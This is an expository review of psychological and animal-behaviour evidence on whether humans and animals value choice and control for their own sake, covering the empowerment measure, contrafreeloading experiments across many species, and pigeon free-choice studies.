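# Evidence that humans and animals value choice and control for their own sake

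## What it means to value control for its own sake

People who can either press one of two equivalent buttons or let a computer press one for them often press it themselves, although they earn nothing more by doing so. Psychologists call this a choice preference, and students of animal behaviour have also found it in monkeys, rats and pigeons. Other findings seem related. Many animals work for food even when identical food is freely available beside them, and cues that signal a coming choice raise activity in parts of the human brain that respond to reward. Hunger, thirst and profit do not easily explain such behaviour, and a number of psychologists have concluded that people and animals value control for its own sake. Whether they do depends on what that phrase means and on how many other motives could produce the same behaviour.

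In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023), 58 subjects did a computer task in which they first chose between two coloured squares on each trial. One square, the free option, led to a pair of abstract pictures, and the subject selected whichever she liked. The other, the forced option, led to a picture that the computer had picked, and she had to select it. In one block of trials, every picture paid off half of the time, so neither option could earn more than the other on average. Subjects still took the free option on 65% of the test trials in that block.

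### Choice and control

Choice is the freedom to pick among two or more options. Control means that what happens depends on what one does. People often use the words interchangeably because choice and control usually occur together, but each can occur without the other. A woman buying a lottery ticket can choose any ticket on the counter but has no control over her chance of winning, because every ticket is equally likely to win. A learner on a driving test has control of the car, which goes where he steers it, but no choice of route, because the examiner picks every turning.

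The person with the equivalent buttons is like the ticket buyer. Her press doesn't affect her pay, so real control over the pay can't be what draws her to the buttons. Experiments of this kind are therefore direct evidence only about choice, and treating them as evidence about control requires a further premise. Munuera and colleagues mention one such premise, that a choice has value because it represents an opportunity to exercise control.

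Some researchers reserve the word "choosing" for acts that express a preference and call the rest "picking". *The influence of the ownership effect on Chinese children's learning performance* uses this distinction to help explain why a choice sometimes fails to motivate. Someone who does not care which option she gets expresses no preference by selecting one. By this definition the button presser is only picking, so a wish to express her tastes is a poor explanation of why she wants to pick.

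### Wanting a thing for itself

A final desire (philosophers often say "intrinsic") is a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The stock example is a parent's wish that her child do well. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even if they had no bottle to open at the time. But they would lose interest if they learned that every bottle they would ever open had a screw cap, which suggests that they value the corkscrew instrumentally.

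Learned value, which psychologists also call secondary reinforcement, is the value a thing has acquired because reward followed it in the past. A man who gave up ice cream years ago may still brighten at the jingle of an ice cream van. The jingle has no instrumental value for him now, because he expects nothing from it. He likes it only because ice cream followed it when he was a boy.

The same thing can have both kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would sleep badly otherwise. A desire is final if the person wants the thing at least partly for itself, so the father's desire is both final and instrumental. Control is clearly useful, but if people also have a final desire for it, they would still want it to some degree if it stopped being useful. This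 is why experimenters take such care to equalise pay.

A preference for choosing when it pays no better than not choosing is not conclusive evidence that people value choice for its own sake, because learned value outlasts the reward that created it. If choosing for themselves has usually turned out better than letting strangers choose, people may have come to associate choosing with pleasure over a lifetime, and an hour of equal pay in a laboratory will not remove that association. But a learned preference may still be a preference for choice itself. A hockey fan was not born wanting his team to win, yet he may now want it for no further reason. How a desire arose is a separate question from what it is now a desire for, and the answer to the second depends partly on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about.

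The same point applies to evolution. Salge and colleagues observe that an animal that touches fire moves away because the burn hurts, not because it has worked out that burns threaten its survival. Likewise, the desire for control may have evolved because control helped animals' ancestors survive, even though the animals now want it without any thought of survival. Evidence that control is useful therefore doesn't show that animals want it only for its uses.

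A desire can also fall between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. The encyclopedia describes wanting something because it would be an instance of what one wants for itself. For example, a man may hold back from shouting at a noisy drunk because holding back is a way of being civil. Similarly, the button presser may want to be someone who handles her own affairs, and see pressing the button as a small part of that. Pressing would then not be a means to anything, but what she wants for itself would be broader than control over a button.

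All of this concerns what people want. Experiments on preference do not show whether control is good in itself, which is a question in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses questions of this kind.

### Measuring control with empowerment

Control comes in degrees, and a measure from research on artificial agents gives those degrees a number. It rests on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

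H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less, about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it, starting from a present state s, it is

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

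The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before one knows the action, and the last is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a red button always turns on a red lamp, a green button always turns on a green lamp, and a person presses each button half of the time. An onlooker who cannot see her hand has 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will turn on. Once he sees which button she pressed, he has none, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

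Now let her press red nine times in ten. The buttons have not changed, but the onlooker can mostly guess the lamp without looking, and the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits. If she always presses red it falls to zero. Mutual information thus reflects her habits as well as her powers. Empowerment removes the habits by taking the largest value that any pattern of pressing could reach:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

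where p(a) is the probability of each available action. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from what the agent does to what happens next. The person who always presses red has an empowerment of 1 bit all the same, because she could press green.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Two buttons with different effects give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and four give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the four buttons share an effect, the agent can reach three states, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Two buttons with the same effect give log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because both lead to the same state. A forced press also gives 0, because the person has only one available action and the onlooker learns nothing about the lamp from watching her hand.

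The same counting works for plans of several steps, which Salge and colleagues illustrate with a maze. Suppose an agent on a floor of squares can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. It has 25 two-step plans, but in the open many of them end on the same square, so it can reach only 13 squares and its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. At the closed end of a corridor one square wide, it can reach only three squares, and its empowerment is 1.6 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will leave the dead end for the open floor even if there is nothing worth having in either place.

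Unreliable buttons need the full formula. Suppose a fault in the wiring makes each press light the other button's lamp with probability p. If the person presses the buttons equally often, the lamps come on equally often too, and the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. Seeing her press leaves the uncertainty about whether the fault has struck, which is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

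That remainder is the same whichever button she presses, so no other pattern of pressing can do better, and her empowerment is 1 − H(p). *Capacity of the Binary Symmetric Channel* (Leslie, 2012) gives the same expression for a noisy communication line. If the buttons light the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so even this small error rate removes nearly half of her control. An error rate of one in four leaves 0.19 bits. At one half, her presses don't change the odds and empowerment is 0. Above one half it rises again, reaching a full bit when the buttons always light the wrong lamp, because she can control the lamps perfectly once she knows the buttons are reversed.

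Her knowledge matters in the intermediate cases too. If the wires cross on half of all days, and a signal shows her each morning whether they have crossed, she has 1 bit of empowerment on any given day. Without the signal she has none, though the machinery is the same. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) claim more generally, in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, that an agent who learns an accurate model of what causes what will necessarily increase its empowerment.

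*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of control as a single goal that could guide any animal or artificial agent. The measure doesn't depend on how good the outcomes are. Salge and colleagues wrote an introduction to it in 2013.

A button for tea and a button for coffee give a person 1 bit of empowerment, and so do a button for tea and a button for a painful shock. Ten switches that work ten lamps nobody cares about give 10 bits, because they can produce 1,024 patterns, while a pair of buttons that decides whether a patient gets her medicine gives 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with great influence over things irrelevant to all her goals to one that would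 let her attain every goal she might have. A person who wanted empowerment for its own sake would, as far as that desire went, be equally indifferent to what she controlled. Most people who say they want control over their lives presumably mean something closer to getting what they aim for.

Empowerment also depends on what counts as a state. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The page ends up the same either way, but what the reader feels and sees while turning it differs. They define what an agent does entirely by what it can perceive. The same ambiguity arises in the task of Munuera and colleagues. In the block where every picture paid off half of the time, a subject in the free branch had no control over her pay, so her empowerment over money was 0. But she chose which picture she got, so her empowerment over pictures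 was 1 bit, compared with 0 in the forced branch. A subject who wanted empowerment in that wider sense would have taken the free option even with no monetary benefit. Instrumental divergence, a related measure of how much the outcome probabilities of freely chosen actions differ, requires the same decision about what to count.

An animal that behaves as if it were maximising empowerment does not necessarily want control. It could drift towards open ground and movable objects because it likes each of them, with no attitude to control. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. They do not make the stronger claim that living things actually compute empowerment.

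### Rival explanations of a choice preference

Even a stable preference for choice at equal pay has several possible sources other than a final desire for control. The most obvious is curiosity about outcomes. The free branch has two buttons to learn about and the forced branch only one, so a curious person will start with the free one. Munuera and colleagues predict that a preference driven by curiosity should decline once there is nothing left to discover. The same holds for someone who explores to find the better-paying button and then sticks to it. Curiosity is hard to distinguish from the wish for control while anything remains unknown, because learning how the buttons work raises empowerment. The two differ in their response to noise, since a television showing static supplies endless novelty but no control. Yiu and colleagues cite it as the classic trap for artificial agents that seek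 information.

If a person prefers the free branch because she likes variety, she should switch between buttons there, and she should be just as happy if a computer did the switching for her.

A person may also want to keep options open because her tastes could change. Someone who does not know whether she will want tea or coffee tomorrow has an instrumental reason to prefer the menu with both. This explanation predicts that people will not prefer the free option when they choose immediately and the prize is money. Of the rival explanations, it is the closest to empowerment, which Salge and colleagues present as a formal version of being prepared. But someone who values choice for its own sake would still want coffee on the menu even if she knew she would take the tea.

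If the preference for choice is learned from reward, its strength should follow the person's history, growing where choosing has been rewarded and shrinking where it has not. It should also eventually fade if choosing stops being rewarded. There is some support for the first prediction. *Choice versus no choice* (Kim, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 38 articles from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences shape behaviour. It found that preferences for choice shifted with the effort required and when experimenters changed the history of reward attached to choosing or not choosing. These results show that reward can change a preference for choice, but they don't rule out that part of the preference has another source.

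People may overrate what they have picked. On one account, deciding between two equally good things causes discomfort, which the person relieves by raising her opinion of the one she took. This can happen only when she does the picking, so the free branch comes to look better. Another account attributes the overrating to small samples. Suppose both buttons in the free branch pay half of the time and she has tried each twice. Her estimate for either button averages 0.5, but if she judges the branch by whichever button has done better so far, her estimate for the branch averages about 0.69. The forced branch has only one button, so her estimate for it isn't inflated in this way. Both accounts predict that the preference for the free branch should shrink when one of its buttons is clearly better than the other, and the sampling account also predicts that it should shrink with practice.

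If people have an illusion of control over chance, they should think a lottery ticket they picked is more likely to win than an identical one someone gave them. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it really did make that outcome more likely. In the exceptions, some participants had believed from the start that the options differed. This is strong evidence against the illusion as a general explanation for why people prefer to choose, though they can still prefer it without any belief about their odds.

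Last, she may dislike being interfered with, even if she does not care about pressing the button as such. She should then object when another person or a program picks for her, but not mind a table with only one button. If she has a final desire for control, the single button should disappoint her just as much as having the choice made for her.

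## Animals that work for food they could have for free

Rats will press a lever for food pellets while a dish of the same pellets stands beside them. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. The rats resemble a person who presses a button she could have left to the computer, because the work brings them only what they could have had without it. *A review of researches on animal's "work"* (Mishima, 2016) summarises an experiment on this behaviour that the psychologist G. D. Jensen reported in 1963. Jensen taught 200 rats that one press of a lever brought one pellet, assigning them at random to 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 or 1,280 presses of training. He then put a dish of 250 pellets in the cage, and 44% of the rats still got at least half of what they ate by pressing.

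The other 56% therefore took most of their food from the dish. Whether Jensen's rats preferred to work depends on the standard used. The psychologist S. R. Osborne said an animal preferred to work only if it earned at least half of its food. Others count any work at all, because optimal foraging theory, which holds that animals get as much energy as they can for as little effort as possible, predicts that an animal with a full dish will never touch the lever. Much of the disagreement about which species contrafreeload comes from these two standards.

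In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, Neuringer (1969) found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets while identical food was freely available. He concluded that producing food can be its own reward. Jensen had already proposed that pressing has an intrinsic appeal for rats. Critics replied that Jensen's explanation merely restates the observation, since the only evidence for the appeal is that the rats press.

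Neuringer's version is a stronger claim because it is about producing food, not just pressing. According to Luck Lab's *Contra-freeloading*, a post by a former student of Neuringer, Neuringer's rats and pigeons stopped responding when their responses no longer brought food. An animal that only enjoyed working the lever would have carried on. The post compares them to people who keep their jobs after winning the lottery but would leave if the employer stopped paying. If this is right, the animals want to bring something about, which is close to wanting control. But other things also stop when a lever stops delivering food, and several of them could explain the behaviour without any wish to produce food.

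### Clicks, lights and unfamiliar dishes

A laboratory food pellet usually arrives with the noise of a motor and the rattle of food dropping into a cup. After hundreds of presses, the animal may have learned to value these noises. Mishima describes a 1973 experiment in which Alferink, Crossman and Cheney tested this idea with pigeons. They trained the birds to peck a red key for grain, raising the number of pecks required in steps to 300, and a light on the feeder came on for three seconds with each delivery. They then left the feeder open, so that the pigeons could eat whenever they liked, and let the pecks produce only the light. The birds pecked more slowly than before, but they kept pecking. When the pecks produced neither food nor light, pecking fell much further. Learned value can therefore sustain a good deal of work when free food is available, even if the work produces no food.

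Animals may also like changes in light and sound that they have never associated with food. Wallace, Osborne and colleagues, also in 1973, gave pigeons a dish of free grain and a lit key they could peck for more. The pigeons pecked the key when doing so produced a click and a change of lighting along with the grain. When the experimenters moved the click and lighting change to the free dish, so that they occurred as the bird put its head in, pecking fell almost to zero. In another experiment, without a key, the birds preferred a dish that lit up when they reached into it to one with a constant light. Wallace and colleagues concluded that producing food has no special attraction and that the birds were seeking the change in their surroundings.

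That conclusion goes too far. The light came on because the pigeon reached in, so the bird controlled the light just as it had controlled the key. The experiment rules out only a preference for earning food in particular. Separating a liking for lights from a liking for causing them would have required a third dish whose light came on equally often whatever the bird did. Several researchers, including Neuringer, also found that animals did not keep working for lights and clicks alone.

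Another explanation is that the animals avoided the free food out of fear. In many early experiments, including Jensen's, the animals first saw the dish of free food on the day of the test, and rats are wary of new things. Mitchell and colleagues alternated rats between the lever and the dish to give them equal experience of both, and the rats then preferred the dish. But Carder and Beckman found no significant difference between rats that had a full dish beside them throughout training and rats that had an empty one, and Mishima lists eleven studies in which animals still worked for food after equal exposure to both sources. Unfamiliarity may have inflated Jensen's figure, but it can't account for these later results.

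In their review *Free food or earned food?*, Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997) accepted that learned value and unequal exposure may explain the experiments with intensive training. They added that animals also contrafreeload without any prior training, so neither can be the whole explanation. Osborne (1977) had suggested looking at the training to judge why an animal finds a light or click rewarding. If the light or click regularly accompanied food, its appeal is probably learned, and if it never did, the animal probably likes the change for itself.

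### Conditions that strengthen or weaken the behaviour

Hunger usually reduces contrafreeloading. This is easier to understand if pressing the lever serves some interest other than getting food, which a hungry animal puts off. If the lever were just another way to get food, a hungrier animal should use it more. Tarte and Snyder did find that hungrier rats earned more of their food when they compared seven levels of food deprivation, but most later studies found the reverse.

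Effort also reduces the preference for earned food. Carder and Berkowitz required rats to press once, twice or ten times for each pellet. The rats preferred earned food at one or two presses, but preferred free food from the dish at ten. This suggests that they value earning their food only mildly.

According to Inglis and colleagues, animals work most when the earned food comes with a moderate amount of change in lights and sounds, and less when it comes with very little or a great deal. Animals that have worked for food before also tend to work more for food they could have for free, as the learned-value explanation predicts.

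Barren housing also seems to increase contrafreeloading. In three studies, rats raised with little to see or hear were more likely to contrafreeload than others, perhaps because they take longer to tire of the changes that pressing a lever produces. Tarte, Townsend and Vernon compared rats from four kinds of cage and got a different result. Rats from ordinary cages and cages with running wheels earned much of their food, while rats from barren cages and cages full of toys ate mostly from the dish. The experimenters attributed the result to the mismatch between the rats' home cages and the test cage. If boredom drives contrafreeloading, the rats with toys behaved as expected, but the rats from barren cages should have pressed most.

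### Working to keep an estimate up to date

Inglis and colleagues explain contrafreeloading as a way of gathering information. In the wild, a feeding place that is poor today may be the best one next week, after better places have run out. An animal can discover this only by going there, and what it learned on its last visit becomes less reliable over time. An animal that occasionally visits a poor source gets a little less food now but may avoid a long search later. In the cage, the lever is the poorer source because the rat has to press it for each pellet, and the rat presses to keep its estimate of what the lever provides up to date.

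Inglis and colleagues think that animals find the sights and sounds of earned food rewarding because attending to such things was useful in changing environments. On this view, a rat might want the stimulation for its own sake, with no further purpose in mind, even though the desire evolved because it was useful. Similarly, an animal avoids fire because burns hurt, though the pain evolved because it helps prevent injury.

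Their own model uses fuzzy logic, a method of calculating with conditions that hold to a degree, such as being fairly hungry. A simpler inequality gives the main predictions. Let c be the cost of checking the lever and q the probability that the dish will fail before the next check. Let v be what the animal saves, if the dish does fail, by knowing how the lever now stands. If the lever's yield changes with probability h in any hour, the probability of at least one change in t hours is 1 − (1 − h)^t. A check is worth its cost when

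q v [1 − (1 − h)^t] > c.

Suppose that q v is five times c and that h is 5%. The animal should check once the probability of a change passes 20%, which takes about four and a half hours. If the work doubles, the probability has to reach 40%, and the animal should wait about ten hours. Hunger also delays checking, because working the lever takes time away from eating the easy food. If the animal knows that nothing ever changes, h is 0 and it should never check again. This also means an animal may sample food it doesn't eat, because it wanted information about the food.

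Forkman gave Mongolian gerbils three containers of sand, one with no seeds, one with 30 and one with 250, and the gerbils took the most seeds from the one with 30. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* cites a related result that gerbils prefer food that is difficult to reach when the food is hidden, but choose food that is easy to reach when they can see both. Seeing the food removes much of the reason to investigate, but would give a gerbil that enjoyed the digging itself no reason to change its preference.

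Inglis and Shepherd tested the prediction about uneaten food with wild rats. Two levers were equally good sources of food until the experimenters added a drug that rats dislike to the food from one of them. At the first measurement, about 65% of the presses were on that lever, and the rats ate about half of the food it delivered. In two later measurements, they still made 30 to 40% of their presses there but ate only about a tenth of the food. They had good reason to monitor a source that had turned bad, and it's hard to see what else they gained from pressing that lever.

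In McGowan's *Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading* (2007), captive grizzly bears spent more time on devices with food hidden inside than on empty ones, but did not always eat the food they extracted. McGowan also made mice work progressively harder to reach various resources. The mice worked hardest for a chance to contrafreeload and for items with no food value, and their motivation stayed high as the required effort rose. Among domestic fowl, roosters behaved as energy maximisers, while hens varied.

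The information account is weak because animals work much more than they need to if they are only checking whether the lever still works. The Luck Lab post objects that some animals respond at very high rates with free food present, which does not look like occasional checking. Jensen's figures raise the same problem. A rat that eats 60 pellets in a session and earns half of them presses 30 times, and after ten presses it has little left to learn about a lever that delivers food every time. Inglis and colleagues could reply that food sources in nature run out, so each pellet shows only that the lever worked once more. That reply is somewhat convincing for a newly trained rat, but less so for an animal that has had the same reliable source every day for weeks.

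Animals may also want information that is useless to them. The same post mentions monkeys that work to learn the size of the next reward, although knowing it has no lasting value and does not affect whether they receive the reward. If animals can keep seeking information after it stops being useful, a high rate of pressing is weaker evidence against the account, but the account then no longer predicts how much an animal will press.

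### Cats, pigs, dogs and parrots

Contrafreeloading is widespread but far from universal. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) offered pet cats food at home in a tray and in a plastic puzzle of the same size, from which the cats had to scoop it with their paws. Three of the 20 cats would not eat from the puzzle in training. The other 17 had ten half-hour trials with equal amounts of food in the puzzle and the tray, and none ate more from the puzzle. The researchers classed eight cats as freeloaders, five as weak contrafreeloaders and four as willing contrafreeloaders.

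Even the four willing cats may not have liked the work. They took 43 to 50% of their food from the puzzle, but they were also the cats that ate most of the food on offer. A cat that empties both containers scores exactly 50% whether or not it likes puzzles, and two of the four did score 50%. Across all the cats, those that ate more from the tray also tended to eat more from the puzzle, which suggests that they used the puzzle because of appetite. An earlier study of six laboratory cats found no contrafreeloading, but the experimenters kept those cats at 85 to 90% of their normal weight, and hunger usually suppresses the behaviour. Delgado and colleagues fed their cats normally and still found no preference for work.

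How much pigs work for food they could have for free varies with the task. Young and Lawrence (2003), in *Do domestic pigs in controlled environments contrafreeload?*, housed six pigs for three periods of 120 hours with free food and a device that delivered the same food for work. The pigs earned only 5% of what they ate. It made no difference whether the device required exactly five responses or a varying number that averaged five. Under the information account, one might expect more work at the less predictable device, but the pigs worked so little that the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. De Jonge and colleagues found that pigs tended to work for food when the work consisted of foraging for it. Pigs root in the ground by nature, so perhaps they like rooting itself, which a device that merely requires responses does not offer.

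Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, gave 38 dogs ten meals each, divided between a tray and a mat of fabric strips that hid the food. The dogs were willing to search the mat while food remained in the tray, but they did not prefer to go to it first. Dogs whose owners rated them as heavier went to the mat first more often. Rothkoff and colleagues also reviewed research on other species. Starlings, crows and Siamese fighting fish have shown a preference for earned food, while results for rats, pigs and domestic chickens are mixed. White Leghorn hens work less for food than their ancestor, the red jungle fowl, perhaps because breeders favoured egg laying and the hens' food is dependable. That explanation fits cats poorly, since they hunt and will even leave a meal to catch more prey.

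Grey parrots also work for some of their food when the same food is free. Van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij (2023), in *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots*, gave 21 birds two bowls and two pipe feeders every day for four weeks, each holding 60 grams of pellets. Healthy birds got 39.3% of their food from the pipes, and birds that habitually plucked their own feathers got 21.1%. The amount did not decline over the month, which is hard to explain if the parrots were only learning about the pipes. They usually ate from a bowl first and turned to the pipes later, which is consistent with hunger making animals less willing to work for food.

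Convenience may explain some of that 39.3%, however. The parrots ate 68 grams a day on average, more than any one container held, and often nearly emptied their favourite one. Most preferred the upper bowl, which hung near their perch, beside the more popular pipe feeder. When that bowl ran low, a bird could pick pellets from the pipe or climb down to the other bowl, and the pipe may have been easier. Six of the 21 birds took less than 5 grams a day from the pipes or did not use them.

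Individual differences are larger in budgerigars. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, tested 12 birds with open food, food under wood shavings, and food under shavings and plastic wrap, offering two of these at a time. When the birds had not gone without food, they went first to the harder container in 31 trials and to the easier one in 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of the birds spent most of their time at the harder containers, and one spent none there. After eight hours without food, the birds spent less of their time at the wrapped container. However, time at a container is a poor measure of a preference for working for food, because untrained birds spent time at the wrapped food in 37 trials and failed to get any of it in 27 of them.

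*Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* (Smith, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative experiment on parrots. It tested whether animals contrafreeload when they regard the task as play, using eight kea, which are playful parrots from New Zealand. The kea chose between a cup with a lid and a cup without one. When both held the same food, they opened the lidded cup in 126 of 288 trials (44%). They nearly always opened it when it held the better food, but did so in only 23 of 288 trials (8%) when it held the worse food. When both cups were empty, however, they chose the lidded one in 107 of 160 trials (67%).

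These figures suggest that kea like opening lids a little, enough to do it when the food is the same but not enough to give up better food. One bird, Bruce, opened the lidded cup half of the time when the food was identical, but then left the food in 13 of 18 cases, so he can hardly have been opening it to eat. The kea were less keen on cracking nuts. They chose walnuts without shells almost every time, whereas two of five Grey parrots preferred to crack the nut. An animal with a general desire to earn its food, or to bring things about, should be less particular about the task. The variation fits better with a liking for certain activities, which differs between species and individuals. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, maned wolves in zoos took half of their diet from food scattered among plants when they could also have eaten from a tray, and maned wolves naturally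 search through vegetation.

### How much control a lever adds

Suppose a rat can press a lever, eat from a dish or do neither, and the lever and dish always provide a pellet. If the only outcomes are getting a pellet and not getting one, the rat's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The lever adds nothing to this, because the dish alone lets the rat eat or not eat. If the click of the feeder also counts, the rat can produce a pellet with a click, a pellet without one, or no pellet. Its empowerment is then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, of which the lever contributes 0.58.

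Even under the wider count, pressing the lever does not increase the rat's empowerment. A rat with a lever and a dish has 1.58 bits whichever it uses, just as the woman who always presses the red button still has 1 bit. A rat that wanted empowerment should object to losing the lever, but wanting empowerment gives it no reason to press. The ordinary contrafreeloading experiment records which source the animal uses, but not what it would give up to keep both.

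The dish of free food can run out. A rat that looked far enough ahead might press the lever for food to save what is in the dish, which would keep both options open for longer. If so, the share of its food that it earns should rise as the dish empties. But a rat might also save food just to have some later, so this rise would not be good evidence that rats value control for its own sake.

Experiments that deliver the free food on a timer instead of in a dish test the question more directly. In 1970, Singh trained rats in two connected boxes, one black and one white. In one box, food came after 1, 3 or 11 presses, depending on the group. In the other, it came by itself, at the average interval the rat had needed to earn it. A rat in the timer box can't affect when food comes, so it has 0 bits of empowerment over deliveries, while a rat that gets a pellet for every press can choose whether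 to have one now, which is 1 bit. Singh's rats preferred to earn their food. Five- and six-year-old children who could get marbles by pressing a lever or by sitting in a chair some distance away also preferred to earn them, and got 63% of their marbles from the lever.

The comparison between the groups of rats gives less support to empowerment. Over eleven possible presses, a rat that earns a pellet with each press can end up with any number from 0 to 11, which is 12 outcomes, or 3.58 bits. A rat that needs eleven presses per pellet can end up with one pellet or none, which is 1 bit. The advantage of the lever box over the timer box should therefore shrink as the number of presses per pellet rises, but Singh found the same preference for the lever at all three press requirements. When Morgan repeated the comparison in 1974 with similar boxes, and schedules on which a press produced food only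 after some time had passed, his rats preferred the free food. Mishima also points out that food on a timer often leads animals to repeat whatever they were doing when it arrived, so the timer box may involve as much effort as the lever.

Effort may also make the food itself more attractive. Clement and colleagues (2000) trained pigeons to peck once before one rewarded colour appeared and 20 times before another. When later offered both colours, the pigeons preferred the one that had followed 20 pecks. Two later studies found the effect and four did not. If the effect is real, a rat might learn to value earned pellets more because they came after work, without any wish for control.

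A lever that gives food at random would help separate a desire for control from a desire for information. If a press brings food half the time and not pressing never does, empowerment is highest when the rat presses 40% of the time, so that food comes 20% of the time. An onlooker's uncertainty about the food is then 0.72 bits. Seeing whether the rat presses reduces this to 0.4 bits on average, because the result of each press is still uncertain. Empowerment is the difference, 0.32 bits, about a third of what a reliable lever gives. A rat that wants control should prefer the reliable lever, while one that is gathering information should spend more time on the erratic lever, at least until it has learned the odds. To keep the average amount of food per press equal, the experimenter could have the erratic lever give two pellets each time it delivers food, and could leave a full dish in the cage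 so that the rat needs neither lever.

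## Pigeons, rats and monkeys offered a choice of choosing

In contrafreeloading experiments, earned food differs from free food in control, effort and feeder noise. Other experiments require the same work for the same food on both sides, and vary only whether the animal has a choice on the way. Munuera and colleagues, who used a version for people, trace this design to an experiment that Voss and Homzie reported in 1970, in which rats preferred the side that gave them a choice. Most of the later work used pigeons.

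### The two-stage design

A hungry pigeon first faces two white keys, one leading to a free branch of the experiment and the other to a forced branch. Pecking a key opens its branch only every so often, after 30 seconds on average in the earliest pigeon version. The white keys then go dark and coloured keys light up. Two coloured keys work in the free branch, and one works in the forced branch. In either branch, the first peck on a working key after 20 seconds brings a few seconds of grain, and then the white keys come back on.

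Researchers measure preference by the share of first-stage pecks on each white key. Second-stage pecking would be a poor measure because it depends on how the bird must peck to get food. If a key delivers food only for slow pecking, the bird will peck slowly however much it likes that key. The two white keys have the same pecking requirement, so a difference in pecking between them should reflect the second stage each one leads to.

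Pigeons often favour one side for no apparent reason, so experimenters swap the branches and look for a shift. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, describe a hypothetical bird that makes 64% of its pecks on the left when the free branch is there, but 28% on the left when the free branch is on the right. Its neutral point is about 46%, and the free branch shifts its pecking 18 points in either direction. Real shifts are much smaller. In their own data, a typical bird made about 52.5% of its pecks on the free side, roughly what one would expect if that side gave 10% more food.

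Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, reported the first result with pigeons. According to Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, the three birds' pecking followed the free branch in 20 of 21 comparisons between successive arrangements. Goldsmith repeated the experiment with six hens, and five showed the same pattern. Across all six hens, 38 of 42 shifts were in the predicted direction, compared with 21 expected by chance.

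In the hens' experiment, a small initial bias could have grown, because a hen that pecked one white key more also entered that branch more often and ate more there. Goldsmith therefore changed the schedule so that the hens entered both branches equally often. The preference remained, with 33 of 42 shifts as predicted, but was weaker in most of the birds. The new schedule forced the hens to keep pecking the side they liked less, which may have hidden some of the preference. Shortening the first stage usually strengthens preferences, but doing so in a third experiment did not restore the original strength.

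### Lights, key size and favourite places

A pigeon might prefer two lit keys to one simply because they are brighter and more colourful. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, removed this difference by lighting four keys in both branches. The free branch had three green keys and one red, and the forced branch had one green and three red, so both displays had the same number of lights and colours. Only green keys led to food, and the food was the same for each. The four pigeons consistently preferred the free branch.

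Two keys also give a pigeon more area to peck than one key of the same size. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, used keys of three sizes to test whether this explains the preference for choice. Pigeons usually preferred one medium key to two small ones, so a dislike of small keys could outweigh the preference for choice. But they were mostly indifferent between one medium key and one large key, and they reliably preferred two medium keys to one large key, so extra area does not explain the preference.

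Another explanation is harder to rule out: animals may have favourite places to peck. In the four-key experiment, when the position of the odd key varied at random, a pigeon that liked the top left key would find it working three times in four in the free branch and only one time in four in the forced branch. Catania and Sagvolden suggest that animals may learn that whatever they prefer at the moment is more often available when they have a choice. A pigeon that had learned this would want the choice as a means of getting its preferred key.

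*The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026), the most recent of these animal experiments, looked for such favourites. Every option in the second stage was rewarded half of the time. Three pigeons preferred the branch with a choice, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred the branch without a choice. Two of the three that preferred choice also strongly favoured one key position in the second stage, so only one of the eleven pigeons had a preference for choice with no obvious connection to a favourite position.

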